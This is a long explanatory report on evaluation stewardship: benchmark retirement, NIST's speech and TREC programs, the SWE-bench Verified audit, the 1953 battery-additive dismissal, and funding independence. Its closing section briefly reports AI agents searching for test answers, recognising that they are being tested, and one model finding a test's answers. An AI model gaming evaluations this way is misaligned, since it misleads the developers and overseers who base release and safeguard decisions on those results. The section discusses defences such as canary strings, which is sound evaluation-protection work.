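The method can also show how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between repeated runs. A set of models averaged about 83% on both a task with word problems about small tables and a task on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. A steward who replaced the table problems would therefore be more likely to change the average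 by accident, while repeated runs would steady the logic scores more.

NIST also estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, and found that the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either the questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models, or the labels were inaccurate. In both cases, a steward who asks experts to write new questions "as hard as the old ones" has little assurance that they will be as hard for a model, and needs to run some models on both sets to find out.

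## When should a test be retired, and who decides?

A steward who introduces a new test also has to decide what to do with the old one. The steward can stop running the old test, or go further and advise people not to use its data. NIST has stopped running many tests well before systems reached the maximum score, and researchers have often kept using the data for years.

### Moving on in speech recognition

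In speech recognition, the sponsors largely decided when to move to harder tasks. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, program managers generally gave researchers these tasks once they had clearly made substantial progress.

Resource Management, an early speech recognition test, used sentences that people read aloud from a script, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", and had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years. DARPA's researchers then planned a replacement that used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) gives a best error rate for speakers new to the system of 16.6% with the vocabulary limited to 5,000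 words, and 32.8% with 20,000 words.

The table gives the lowest word error rates on four kinds of material. Conditions also changed within each row, so the figures are only a rough guide to progress.

| Material | Early result | Later result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval database requests, read aloud | About 20% (1989) | 3.6% (1991) | 0.1% |
| Business news, read aloud | 16.6% (1992) | 6.6% (1995) | 0.4% |
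| Radio and television news | 27% (1995) | 13.5% (1998) | – |
| Telephone conversations | About 67% (1994) | About 40% (1996) | 4% |

When attention moved from the naval requests to the *Wall Street Journal*, the best system still made about 36 times as many errors on the requests as a human listener. The sponsors were right not to wait for systems to match people, because read sentences left out much of what makes ordinary speech difficult, and further progress on them would not have revealed the problem. One of the best systems on *Wall Street Journal* sentences got about 67% of the words wrong in telephone conversations. In one experiment that Lippmann describes, people held conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. The error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings, although the words were the same.

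NIST's decision to end its broadcast news tests in 1999 is harder to judge. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate was still falling, from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998, a drop of a sixth. But by then the test no longer showed significant differences between the scores of the three leading systems.

The transcripts were also already good enough for some uses. In a 1998 test of searching news recordings, a University of Massachusetts group achieved a mean average precision of 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with a speech recogniser's output. Removing every transcription error would have improved its search by only about 12%.

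NIST had also gotten more out of the same recordings by limiting processing time. The system with the 13.5% error rate took about 2,000 hours to process an hour of speech. The best system that took less than ten hours had an error rate of 16.1%, about the same as the best system of any speed a year earlier. A steward can sometimes extend a test's life by measuring something else that users care about.

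After the series ended, NIST continued to test the task in a new series, which began in 2002 with broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. NIST tested broadcasts and telephone calls until 2004, then concentrated on meetings until 2009. Telephone speech in particular had been far from solved in the late 1990s. The lowest overall error rate that the speech research group ISIP lists for NIST's fall 1997 test was 44.9%.

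### How long TREC's tracks last

TREC ended its main test, the *ad hoc* task, while it was still popular. Systems searched a fixed set of documents for topics they had not seen before. Eighteen groups entered in 1992 and 41 in 1999, the task's last year, and NIST's *Proceedings 1999* still described it as the main task.

Since 1994, TREC has also had *tracks*, each devoted to a particular search problem. Soboroff and Awad list how many groups entered each one. Of the 61 tasks that ended before TREC 2025, counting the ad hoc task, 39 ran at TREC for three years or less and only eight for six or more.

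| Task | Years it ran | Groups in first year | Groups in last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Web | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| Ad hoc | 8 | 18 | 41 |
| Microblog | 5 | 58 | 16 |
| Deep Learning | 5 | 16 | 14 |
| Medical | 2 | 29 | 24 |

These figures understate how long TREC works on a subject, because a track often has a successor. A track on conversational search ran from 2019 to 2022, and its successor, IKAT, ran until 2025. IKAT's last round included a test with a simulated user, and TREC started a track on user simulation in 2026. Short runs also suit the tracks' purpose. Soboroff and Awad describe tracks as incubators and note that the first round often defines what the problem really is.

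No track continues automatically. For 2027, TREC required every current track to apply again by September 27, 2026, and to compete with proposals for new ones. The rule is not new, since NIST's *Call for Proposals for TREC 2023* contains it too. A program committee decides, and it warns that it generally has to end one track to make room for another. It looks for four things:

- a volunteer who will argue for the track and coordinate it;
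- enough interested researchers;
- suitable documents and qualified assessors;
- a good fit with the other tracks.

NIST's video evaluations have also made task selection more formal. The *Call for New Task Proposals at TRECVID 2026* explains that the organisers used to choose tasks informally, but introduced formal proposals when they received more suggestions than the seven tasks they could run.

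The advantage of this system is that nobody has to prove a test is broken to end it. Each test's supporters must show every year why it deserves the money and the assessors' time. The disadvantage is that the committee's criteria favour tests that people want to work on, so a test with a valuable ten-year trend could lose its place because its coordinator retired or researchers became bored with it.

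Participants also get little notice. The committee promised its 2027 decisions by October 16, 2026, less than three months before the new cycle. The short notice does limited harm at TREC because the old test collections remain available. But their availability also lets people keep using a collection long after its track has ended, with nobody responsible for checking whether it still works.

### Can a test collection expire?

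For example, papers at two search conferences in 2024 cited the Deep Learning track's 2019 collection 32 times. Developers also often train new search systems to imitate older ones that did well on this collection, so a system can gradually fit the original assessors' opinions even if its developer never trains on their judgments.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* by having new people judge passages that assessors had already seen. The re-judging of TREC-8, by contrast, had mainly been a search for relevant documents that the original pools missed.

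They recruited eight search researchers and assigned two to each of the 43 queries. The researchers judged every passage that the original assessor had considered at least related to the query, and a sample of the others. They used the original four grades, from 0 for "not relevant" to 3 for "perfectly relevant", but did not see the original judgments.

Many of the queries were ambiguous because they came from Bing's search logs, with no explanation of what the person had wanted. One was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One researcher imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and wanted only the connection between them, and rejected almost every passage.

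The original and new judgments overlapped by only about 15% on the four grades, and by 45% to 48% after Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. The ranking of systems still changed little (Kendall's tau of about 0.90).

The main measure was *nDCG@10*, which scores the first ten results by their grades and gives more weight to those near the top. An evaluator divides each result's grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the ten values, and divides that total by the one for the best possible order. Suppose a query has three relevant passages, with grades 3, 2 and 1, and a system returns them in the top three places but in the order 2, 3, 1. Its total is 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39. The best order would give 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76, so the system scores 4.39/4.76 = 0.92.

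To estimate how high a system could reasonably score, Parry and colleagues treated the new judges as a search system. They ranked the passages by the average of the two new grades and scored this ranking against the original judgments, which gave 0.81. A careful reader who interprets some queries differently from the original assessor might therefore get about 0.81, and a system that scored 0.90 would probably be reproducing that assessor's interpretations. The leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80.

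Some systems did much worse under the new judgments. When the language model GPT-4o reordered results from BM25, an older word-matching formula, it fell significantly in the ranking. It held up better when it started from a stronger system's results. Parry and colleagues think the most likely reason is the model's sensitivity to the order of the passages it receives. RankZephyr, which was trained to be less sensitive to order, often moved up.

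Parry and colleagues conclude that test collections can expire. Their estimate of the ceiling supports this better than the falls in the ranking do, because sensitivity to order is a weakness in a model, not a sign that it has overfitted to the assessors. The estimate is uncertain by about ±0.05, since it depends on 43 queries and a few judges, but it is still enough to show that a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 among the best systems means very little.

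The collection can still measure progress in finding all the relevant passages, even if it can no longer show which of the best systems puts better passages at the top. When Parry and colleagues counted only passages that someone had judged, the new judges' combined ranking had 86% of the relevant ones in its first 100 places, while the four systems in the comparison had between 65% and 69%.

### Rules for retirement

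AI benchmarks often have no equivalent of TREC's program committee. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a procedure for retiring, or *deprecating*, them. Full deprecation means that people should stop using the whole benchmark to evaluate models. Partial deprecation removes or repairs the faulty parts. The paper gives seven reasons for considering either:

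| Reason | Example or explanation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum | Depends on the case |
| Contamination | Models have memorised items | Usually partial: remove leaked items or vary them |
| Statistical bias | A model does well by always giving the commonest answer | Usually partial: rebalance the items |
| Errors in the answers | One study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Partial or full, depending on how many |
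| Obsolete task | Unscrambling letters, in a test of reasoning | Usually full |
| Outdated assumptions | Finding a single fact in a long text, when real users need several facts combined | Usually full |
| Changes in meaning | People now understand a label differently | Depends on the case |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They compare their criteria to case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. This flexibility is sensible because benchmarks differ so much, but in the early years people could easily disagree about whether, for example, a 5% error rate was too high.

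The benchmark's creators would normally act first because they know it best. If they had run out of money or refused, a government agency, an industry body or a public-interest group could put the benchmark on a list of deprecated tests. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a government safety institute finds flaws in a university's benchmark for whether models can help make controlled chemicals. The institute urgently needs a reliable test, so it lists the benchmark at once and tells the university afterwards. The university appeals and produces a corrected version.

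Whoever retires a benchmark would publish a report with the reasons, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on interpreting old results. The paper's two sample reports give users three and six months' notice. The benchmark's creators could appeal, with a named contact and a deadline for a decision. Researchers and investigators could still get permission to use the benchmark after it is retired.

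San Joaquin and colleagues want outsiders to have this power because of the incentives they see in the industry. A developer has little reason to abandon a benchmark on which its model scores well, and a benchmark's creators have reputations to protect. Changing tests also interrupts a leaderboard and can cast doubt on earlier claims.

### SWE-bench Verified

One of the sample reports retires part of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and recommends SWE-bench Verified as its replacement. In the report's fictional timetable, the change takes effect in November 2025. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

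SWE-bench consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. These tests rejected many correct solutions, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the benchmark with the company's safety policy, which treated the ability to complete programming tasks without help as a key part of one risk level.

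OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for a slowdown in progress, after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the description did not mention. In one case the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

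Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and none of them would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The benchmark was therefore much closer to saturation than that score suggests. It may also have more flaws than the audit found, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed. A test that accepts bad solutions would make a problem look easy, so the audit would probably have missed it.

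OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original programmers' solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points they gained from it. Some of the knowledge may have been legitimate. For example, GPT-5.2 guessed that one solution needed a particular setting because it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting, as an experienced programmer might.

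Under the criteria in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, errors and contamination often call for partial retirement. OpenAI could have deleted the 82 flawed problems and kept the other 418. It had good reason to go further because all the problems came from public projects, and it could not be sure which ones a future model would have seen. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. The same check found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

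OpenAI was an obvious candidate to retire the Verified version because it had created it. But OpenAI also sells models that compete on the benchmark. It stopped reporting its own scores before it explained why, and it gave other users no transition period. Its evidence of contamination is convincing mainly because it includes OpenAI's own model among the contaminated ones and gives examples that outsiders can check.

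OpenAI recommended abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but it could not make anyone else stop using the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results on 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded the software that runs models on the benchmark in February 2026.

### Reasons to keep an old test

The most obvious drawback of retiring a test is that it breaks the trend in scores. A steward can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side, as NAEP did in 2004, but only if it plans the change before the old test becomes useless. Once every leading system scores 98% on the old test, the results provide little information for connecting the two scales. This is an argument for introducing the replacement early and delaying the end of the old test.

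Researchers may also retire tests too soon because new ones are more rewarding. A new benchmark can lead to a publication and new questions, while the tenth round of an old one mostly adds another data point. TREC's three-year tracks work well for exploring new problems but are too short to measure change over a decade. A steward could keep a separate suite for long-term trends, as NAEP does, and exempt it from competing with new proposals.

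A more serious danger is that developers will drop tests on which they do badly. A company could point to real flaws in such a test and ignore similar flaws in one on which it does well. San Joaquin and colleagues worry about companies keeping bad tests, but the same self-interest can also lead companies to drop tests, so developers should not decide alone. A steward could make selective retirement harder by publishing its criteria before it knows the scores and requiring every developer to report a final result on the old test.

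Repairing a test is sometimes better than retiring it. Researchers were still using a test set from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, decades after the first results on it. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected the test set's transcripts and changed the official scoring method. Even commercial systems could then achieve word error rates below 5%. Many of the apparent mistakes had come from the reference transcripts or the scoring. To keep results comparable over time after such a repair, someone has to rescore the old systems' output, as NIST did in machine translation.

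A test that no longer separates the best systems can still detect when a new version has become worse, or compare small, cheap models that score well below the maximum. Some of its problems may also be sound. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers found no serious flaw in about 56 of the 138 problems, so o3's failures on those were probably real. A saturated test of a dangerous ability can still show that a model has the ability, but not how far the ability extends beyond the test.

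## What kept NIST's evaluations alive and believed through changes of government?

A government can end a test that is neither saturated nor contaminated, or remove the person who runs it. In 1953 a new Secretary of Commerce forced out Allen Astin, the physicist in charge of NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. The Bureau had found no benefit from AD-X2, an additive for car batteries, and the manufacturer had been complaining to Washington for two years. Astin got his job back, but the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

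### The battery additive

Car batteries weaken as hard crystals build up on their plates, and salesmen had long offered salts that were supposed to cure this. The Bureau first condemned such products in 1925, according to Martin (2025). When the California businessman Jess Ritchie began selling AD-X2 in the late 1940s, chemists found it was the usual mixture of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate. Ritchie insisted it was different and asked the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from its general warning.

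In 1950, the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau announce that the National Bureau of Standards had tested AD-X2 and that materials of this kind "are not beneficial". *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's history of the affair, says this went against the Bureau's long-standing policy of avoiding brand names in public statements. Ritchie's sales rose at first, as magazines sided with the small manufacturer, but fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last, after the Bureau published its full results. Ritchie's distributors wrote to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of that year.

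Astin tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. Half the batteries, chosen at random, got the additive, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from ten batteries and could not tell the treated ones from the untreated ones. The test needed untreated batteries because the instructions for AD-X2 also told users to clean the battery, top it up and charge it slowly, which could revive a weak battery on its own. Astin later told senators that if the Bureau had treated every battery, it would have got the same good results as Ritchie's customers.

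Ritchie rejected the outcome. In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee published results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that seemed to support him. The MIT group had used acid so dilute that it is found only in flat or nearly flat batteries, and had not judged whether AD-X2 was useful. The Bureau could reproduce only one of the group's eight findings, and that one made no difference in normal use. But the public had read that two eminent laboratories disagreed.

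In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began stamping Ritchie's mail "Fraudulent" and returning it to the senders. President Eisenhower's administration had taken office a month earlier. Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, helped persuade the Post Office to suspend its order after three days, and on March 24 one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign.

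Weeks made a serious argument to the Senate committee. He said the Bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, but its findings could lead the Federal Trade Commission to stop a company's advertising and the Post Office to stop its mail. A small firm that could not afford experts, he argued, would have to give up. NIST's history accepts his account of the Bureau's power as largely accurate. Weeks did not believe that Ritchie meant to defraud anyone, and a company on whose board Weeks sat had revived an expensive battery with AD-X2. He also thought the choice of the Bureau's director was his. The director did serve at the president's pleasure, although no earlier administration had asked one to leave.

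Weeks's scientific argument was much weaker. He said the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". Repeat orders showed that customers believed in the product. But most customers had not kept untreated batteries for comparison, so they could not know whether the additive or the slow charging had helped.

Many scientists took the remark to mean that the government wanted politically acceptable results. According to Martin, dozens of scientific organisations censured the dismissal. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and its head of weapons research warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile program. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to arrange a review unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks agreed on April 17, the day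 before Astin's resignation was to take effect. Two weeks later Astin spoke about the Bureau's values to about 500 physicists, as APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) recounts.

Weeks reinstated Astin permanently in August, before the Academy's committee had reported. That autumn the committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The order of events fits Martin's argument that the scientists won a political and institutional victory, not a factual one. The senators who doubted the tests never changed their minds. Even the scientists who oversaw the Bureau had at first considered using the dispute to replace Astin with someone they preferred.

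Ritchie won as well. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its complaint in 1956, after an examiner decided that customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence.

Weeks became a strong supporter of the Bureau, and Astin ran it until 1969. But the government kept tight control of the battery results. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) allows only the Department of Commerce to release it. The department also impounded the Bureau's earlier circular on additives and apparently never lifted the ban. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data so that it would survive. A second committee recommended that the secretary share responsibility for policy on product tests, to keep the Bureau out of politics. It also recommended moving the Bureau's weapons work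 to the military, and about 2,000 staff moved that September.

### Tests with little at stake

NIST's evaluations of search and speech technology have had several protections, one of which is that NIST is not a regulator. The Bureau was not a regulator in 1953 either, but this did not protect its director, Astin, in the battery affair. Senator Homer Ferguson asked him whether the Bureau was in effect regulating products when the Post Office acted on its findings. "We are a fact finding organization," Astin replied. He was right, but Ferguson's concern was that other agencies were using those facts to stop a man's business. Testing for regulators cost the Bureau only $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of its budget, but it still led to Astin's dismissal.

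The low stakes of TREC's results have probably protected it. NIST describes TREC's research as precompetitive, meaning that companies share it before it becomes part of rival products. A low mean average precision may embarrass a company, but nobody stops the company from operating. A safety test lacks this protection if its result determines whether a company may release a model.

### Disclaimers, consent and written plans

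NIST also tells readers not to treat its results as endorsements. In its notice on the 2012 translation results, it adds that they are not "official findings" of NIST or the US government, and that the same systems could show different strengths and weaknesses on a different task. TREC's home page, NIST's *Text Retrieval Conference (TREC)* (2000), linked to a statement on product testing and advertising.

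An earlier dispute suggests that such notices do little by themselves. In 1942 the Bureau tested a waterproof paint called Aquella and, after one summer, rated two of four walls "excellent". Its report prohibited using the contents in advertising or publication. A later report rated no wall "excellent" and one "poor". In 1944 a New York City board published the first report in full, without the second, and approved the paint. Two magazines then praised it.

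The Bureau's director wrote to one of them with a correction, and more than 20,000 people asked for copies. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of people who hoped to sell the paint, and the Secretary of Commerce retracted the letter, though nobody ever disputed the Bureau's measurements.

A disclaimer works better when someone else can enforce it. Ritchie later advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government, and in 1960 the Federal Trade Commission ordered him to stop.

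In the 1950s, the Bureau's policy was to name a product in its publications only if the manufacturer consented. Groups choose whether to enter the later evaluations, and NIST's 2012 translation results list each group's name beside its scores, which ranged from 0.2908 to 0.4951 on the Arabic progress test. A group that chose to enter is less likely to complain that the test was forced on it. But a company that expects a bad result can stay away, so voluntary testing can miss the products the public most wants tested.

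People who agree to a test in advance may also refuse to accept its result. Before the 1952 test, Astin wrote to Ritchie that Ritchie would be expected to concede if it did not establish the product's usefulness. Ritchie took part, but he did not concede when the result went against him.

Ritchie's main objection was to a change that nobody had written down. His procedure required the testers to replace some of a battery's acid with water if the acid became too dense. The additive itself made the acid slightly denser, so the testers might have had to dilute only the treated batteries, which would have spoiled the comparison. A few days before the test, Astin thought both sides had agreed to a higher density limit and to handle all batteries on the same charging line the same way. Ritchie denied agreeing, called the change "a ruinous deviation" and complained of nine others.

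NIST's later evaluations have written plans. The plan for the 2004 speech tests even specified how to score an "um". Participants can then argue about the rules before they know who has won. A written plan would have taken away Ritchie's best excuse, though he might have found another. The Bureau noted in 1951 that for 25 years, promoters of battery additives had changed their preferred test each time someone refuted the last one.

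### Who paid for TREC?

The evidence for the value of having several sponsors is better. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) lists what each source contributed from 1991 to 2009. The table groups the yearly figures, in millions of 2009 dollars.

| Years | NIST | DARPA | Other government agencies | Outside government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
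| 1991–1993 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1994–1997 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1998–2002 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 2003–2008 | 3.9 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 2009 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

DARPA paid for almost all of TREC in its first three years but contributed nothing from 2003 to 2008. Other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, replaced the money, and in 2005 TREC had 117 participating groups, more than in any earlier year. When the other agencies' contribution fell from $850,000 to $75,000 in 2009, NIST increased its own share and DARPA resumed its funding.

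TREC could cope when one agency changed its plans. It would have been much more exposed to cuts across the whole federal government, which provided about 94% of its funding over the whole period.

The speech evaluations depended more on a single sponsor. DARPA sponsored the first test in 1987, and in 2004 only its contractors took the progress test. Such a test ends when the contracts do, because nobody else has earlier results to compare new ones with.

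After 2004, the series covered only English-language meetings. NIST names itself as the sponsor and gives no reason for the change. DARPA's priorities may have shifted, or the organisers may have found meetings a more interesting problem.

The translation series also lost its continuity when, after the 2012 round, NIST dropped the progress test and moved to the 2015 leaderboard, which used other kinds of text. NIST had described the 2012 round as "part of an ongoing series", and it attracted 22 organisations from ten countries, so a lack of participants does not explain the change.

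### What was TREC worth?

A program that depends on public money needs to show what the money has achieved. In 2008 NIST hired the research institute RTI to estimate TREC's economic benefits. In the resulting study, Rowe and colleagues found that every dollar spent on TREC had brought search researchers in the United States between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

RTI first asked researchers what their work would have cost without TREC, but many could not say. Some thought they would have done different research altogether. RTI therefore ran a survey as a bidding game. Each respondent saw a sum of money and said whether TREC had been worth at least that much to their organisation. The survey then raised the sum after a yes or lowered it after a no until the answer changed.

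For a company with five search researchers and ten years' use of TREC, the first sum offered would have been about $5.7 million. This included $200,000 a year, roughly the price of joining a consortium that supplies language data, plus half the cost of employing the researchers. The lowest sum offered would have been $2 million, and only someone who refused it could name a smaller one. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge the problem that people's answers tend to stay close to the first figure they see.

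RTI based the estimate on 93 respondents who worked in the United States. It had recruited people partly through TREC's own mailing list, and it concedes that many probably answered because they had benefited. Only 28 of the 93 worked for private companies, but companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million in reported benefits. For the higher ratio, $5.07, RTI also assumed that organisations that did not respond had benefited as much, relative to their research spending, as those that did.

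The study's estimate is probably too high because it assumes that without TREC, nobody would have created anything similar for 18 years, although its interviews suggested that another agency might eventually have done so. The study also gives TREC's total cost as $41.7 million in one place, but the contributions it lists add up to $29 million. The smaller figure is probably right, since Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) use it in an academic version of the study.

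Other choices make the estimate too low, because it leaves out researchers abroad and everyone who uses a search engine. Respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. On that basis, Rowe and colleagues calculated that TREC had saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours of searching, but they considered this figure too uncertain to include.

The exact ratios are not very reliable, but the conclusion that TREC paid for itself is fairly safe, because it would hold even if respondents had overstated the program's value threefold. NIST was still using the result in 2016, when a speaker at its *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium* said that each dollar had created $3 to $5 in benefits. Officials defending a budget would probably find that figure more useful than a gain in mean average precision, though there is no direct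 evidence that it won TREC any money.

### Volunteers and users

Volunteers also keep TREC's costs down. Some track coordinators do much more than administration. In the conversational search track, they wrote the conversations themselves. From 2003 to 2007, Oregon Health & Science University led work on test collections for the genomics track, partly with a National Science Foundation grant. In Rowe and colleagues' figures, the $1.9 million from outside government covers such work on collections and methods, but probably not most of the hours that coordinators volunteered.

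Because of volunteers, people outside NIST also knew how to run an evaluation, so more people could carry on if the agency lost staff. But volunteers have other jobs and may move on.

If a government threatened TREC, its users could speak up for it. By 2016 it had served more than 300 organisations on six continents. NIST quotes IBM as saying that taking part had helped improve its products. In RTI's survey, 14% of respondents had cited a TREC paper in a patent filing. Projects modelled on TREC have started in other countries, so the method would survive even if NIST stopped running TREC.

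Companies have less reason to defend a public test, however, when they can build a better one themselves. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s because its document sets had not kept up with those of the search companies.

In 1953 the National Bureau of Standards' supporters had leverage because Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences' review and the military wanted the Bureau's weapons researchers to stay. TREC has many users who would sign a letter supporting it, but no government has yet tested whether they have similar leverage.

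### TREC after a difficult year

TREC began with 22 groups in 1992, peaked at 121 in 2011, was down to 46 in 2023 and recovered to 73, from 23 countries, in 2025. These swings seem to follow the choice of tracks more than changes of government. In 2011, a new track on searching Twitter-style posts attracted almost half of the groups. The recovery began in 2024, when a new track on retrieval-augmented generation drew 25 groups.

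Participation is therefore a poor measure of whether NIST can still run the program. In 2025 TREC postponed a track on detecting changes and held its meeting online on December 11 and 12. Soboroff and Awad describe "an uncertain and challenging calendar" and say that TREC could not have managed without the combined efforts of its community. TREC planned a meeting for November 2026 and an in-person one for November 2027.

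Judging is the more serious problem. Plans for 2027 may not rely on NIST's resources, and that rule would be hard for some current tracks to meet. In one track, systems search news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and write a report in English. Its assessors must be bilingual, and they judge each topic separately in the three foreign languages before checking the citations.

The change could also affect how much people trust the results, because NIST would no longer always control the judging. Track organisers who have to find their own assessors may use their students or a language model, and some organisers also work for groups that compete.

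NIST's legal position gives it some protection from the president's budget plans. Voorhees points out that it is one of only two federal laboratories with their own authorisation and annual appropriation. Congress therefore decides its funding directly. In January 2026 Congress rejected the steep research cuts that President Trump had requested, in a spending package for the fiscal year that included the bill funding the Department of Commerce. CSA News' *Research funding holds steady* (2026) reports that the same bill cut the National Science Foundation's funding by 3%.

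But an appropriation for NIST as a whole does not guarantee money for TREC's assessors. The president still chooses the head of NIST, as in Astin's time. The agency had an acting director when Soboroff and Awad's report on TREC 2025 came out in March 2026.

### Do written rules help?

NIST's evaluations rely mostly on custom for their independence, while official statistics have written rules to protect theirs. Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, which the White House's budget office issued in 2014, requires the main statistical agencies to produce objective figures and requires their parent departments to let them work free of political influence.

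The directive did not protect Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, whom President Trump dismissed in August 2025, hours after the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth. As in Astin's case, rules and customs about how an agency should do its work did not make its head's job secure.

The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, shows what happens when an agency loses its staff and contracts. The Pell Institute's *NCES One Year Later*, by a former employee of the agency, describes the effects of the 2025 cuts. Most work stopped at first, except for NAEP and the main collection of data on colleges, and NAEP lost some of its tests too. The agency missed the legal deadline for its annual report on the condition of education for the first time in its history.

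A year later it had rehired about a dozen people, restored some of the NAEP tests, and kept up some of the collections that the law requires. One new contract was for a survey of graduates, the Department of Education's only way to study what happens to people after college, as the Higher Education Act requires. Most of the sample surveys were still cancelled.

Specific legal duties seem to have helped more than a general promise of independence. A law that requires a particular survey gives supporters something definite to demand and officials a reason to pay for it. The law does not guarantee that the survey will be on time or of good quality. The Pell Institute notes that researchers have been cautious about the quality of the college data.

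The department argued for change in a February 2026 report, which called studies that follow the same students for years duplicative and said that administrative records were cheaper. Records can answer some questions well, such as how many students enrolled, but they are less help with questions that nobody asked at the time. One of the cancelled studies was following students who were in high school in 2022. A later government could revive it but could not interview those students as they were in 2025.

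## Can a safety test be kept secret from a frontier model and its developer?

The steward of an evaluation suite has to keep its test items secret, which is harder with frontier models than with the systems NIST tested earlier. Unlike a speech recogniser, a language model learns from much of the web, including papers about safety tests. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so an outside tester has to send the developer every held-back item. A model working as an agent can search for the answers during the test. It may also recognise that it is being tested, even if nothing has leaked.

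Developers base major decisions on safety test results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the examples of whether a model is ready to release and which safeguards it needs, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

### Keeping tests out of training data

The easiest protection is a *marker string*, often called a canary string. Test creators put the same long random sequence in all of a test's files, and before training a model, developers discard any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the sequence, its training data probably included the files or something that quoted them.

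A marker string keeps a test out of training data only if developers filter out the documents that contain it. BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, had such a string, but OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of the collection had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of the model's published results.

Filtering by marker string can also miss copies of a test. Someone who discusses a test question on a forum will rarely paste in the marker string, and the filter would also miss the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in training data. Marker strings are still worth using because they take almost no effort to add. Anthropic included one in a March 2026 article about a model that had found a test's answers, presumably so that later models would not learn from the article.

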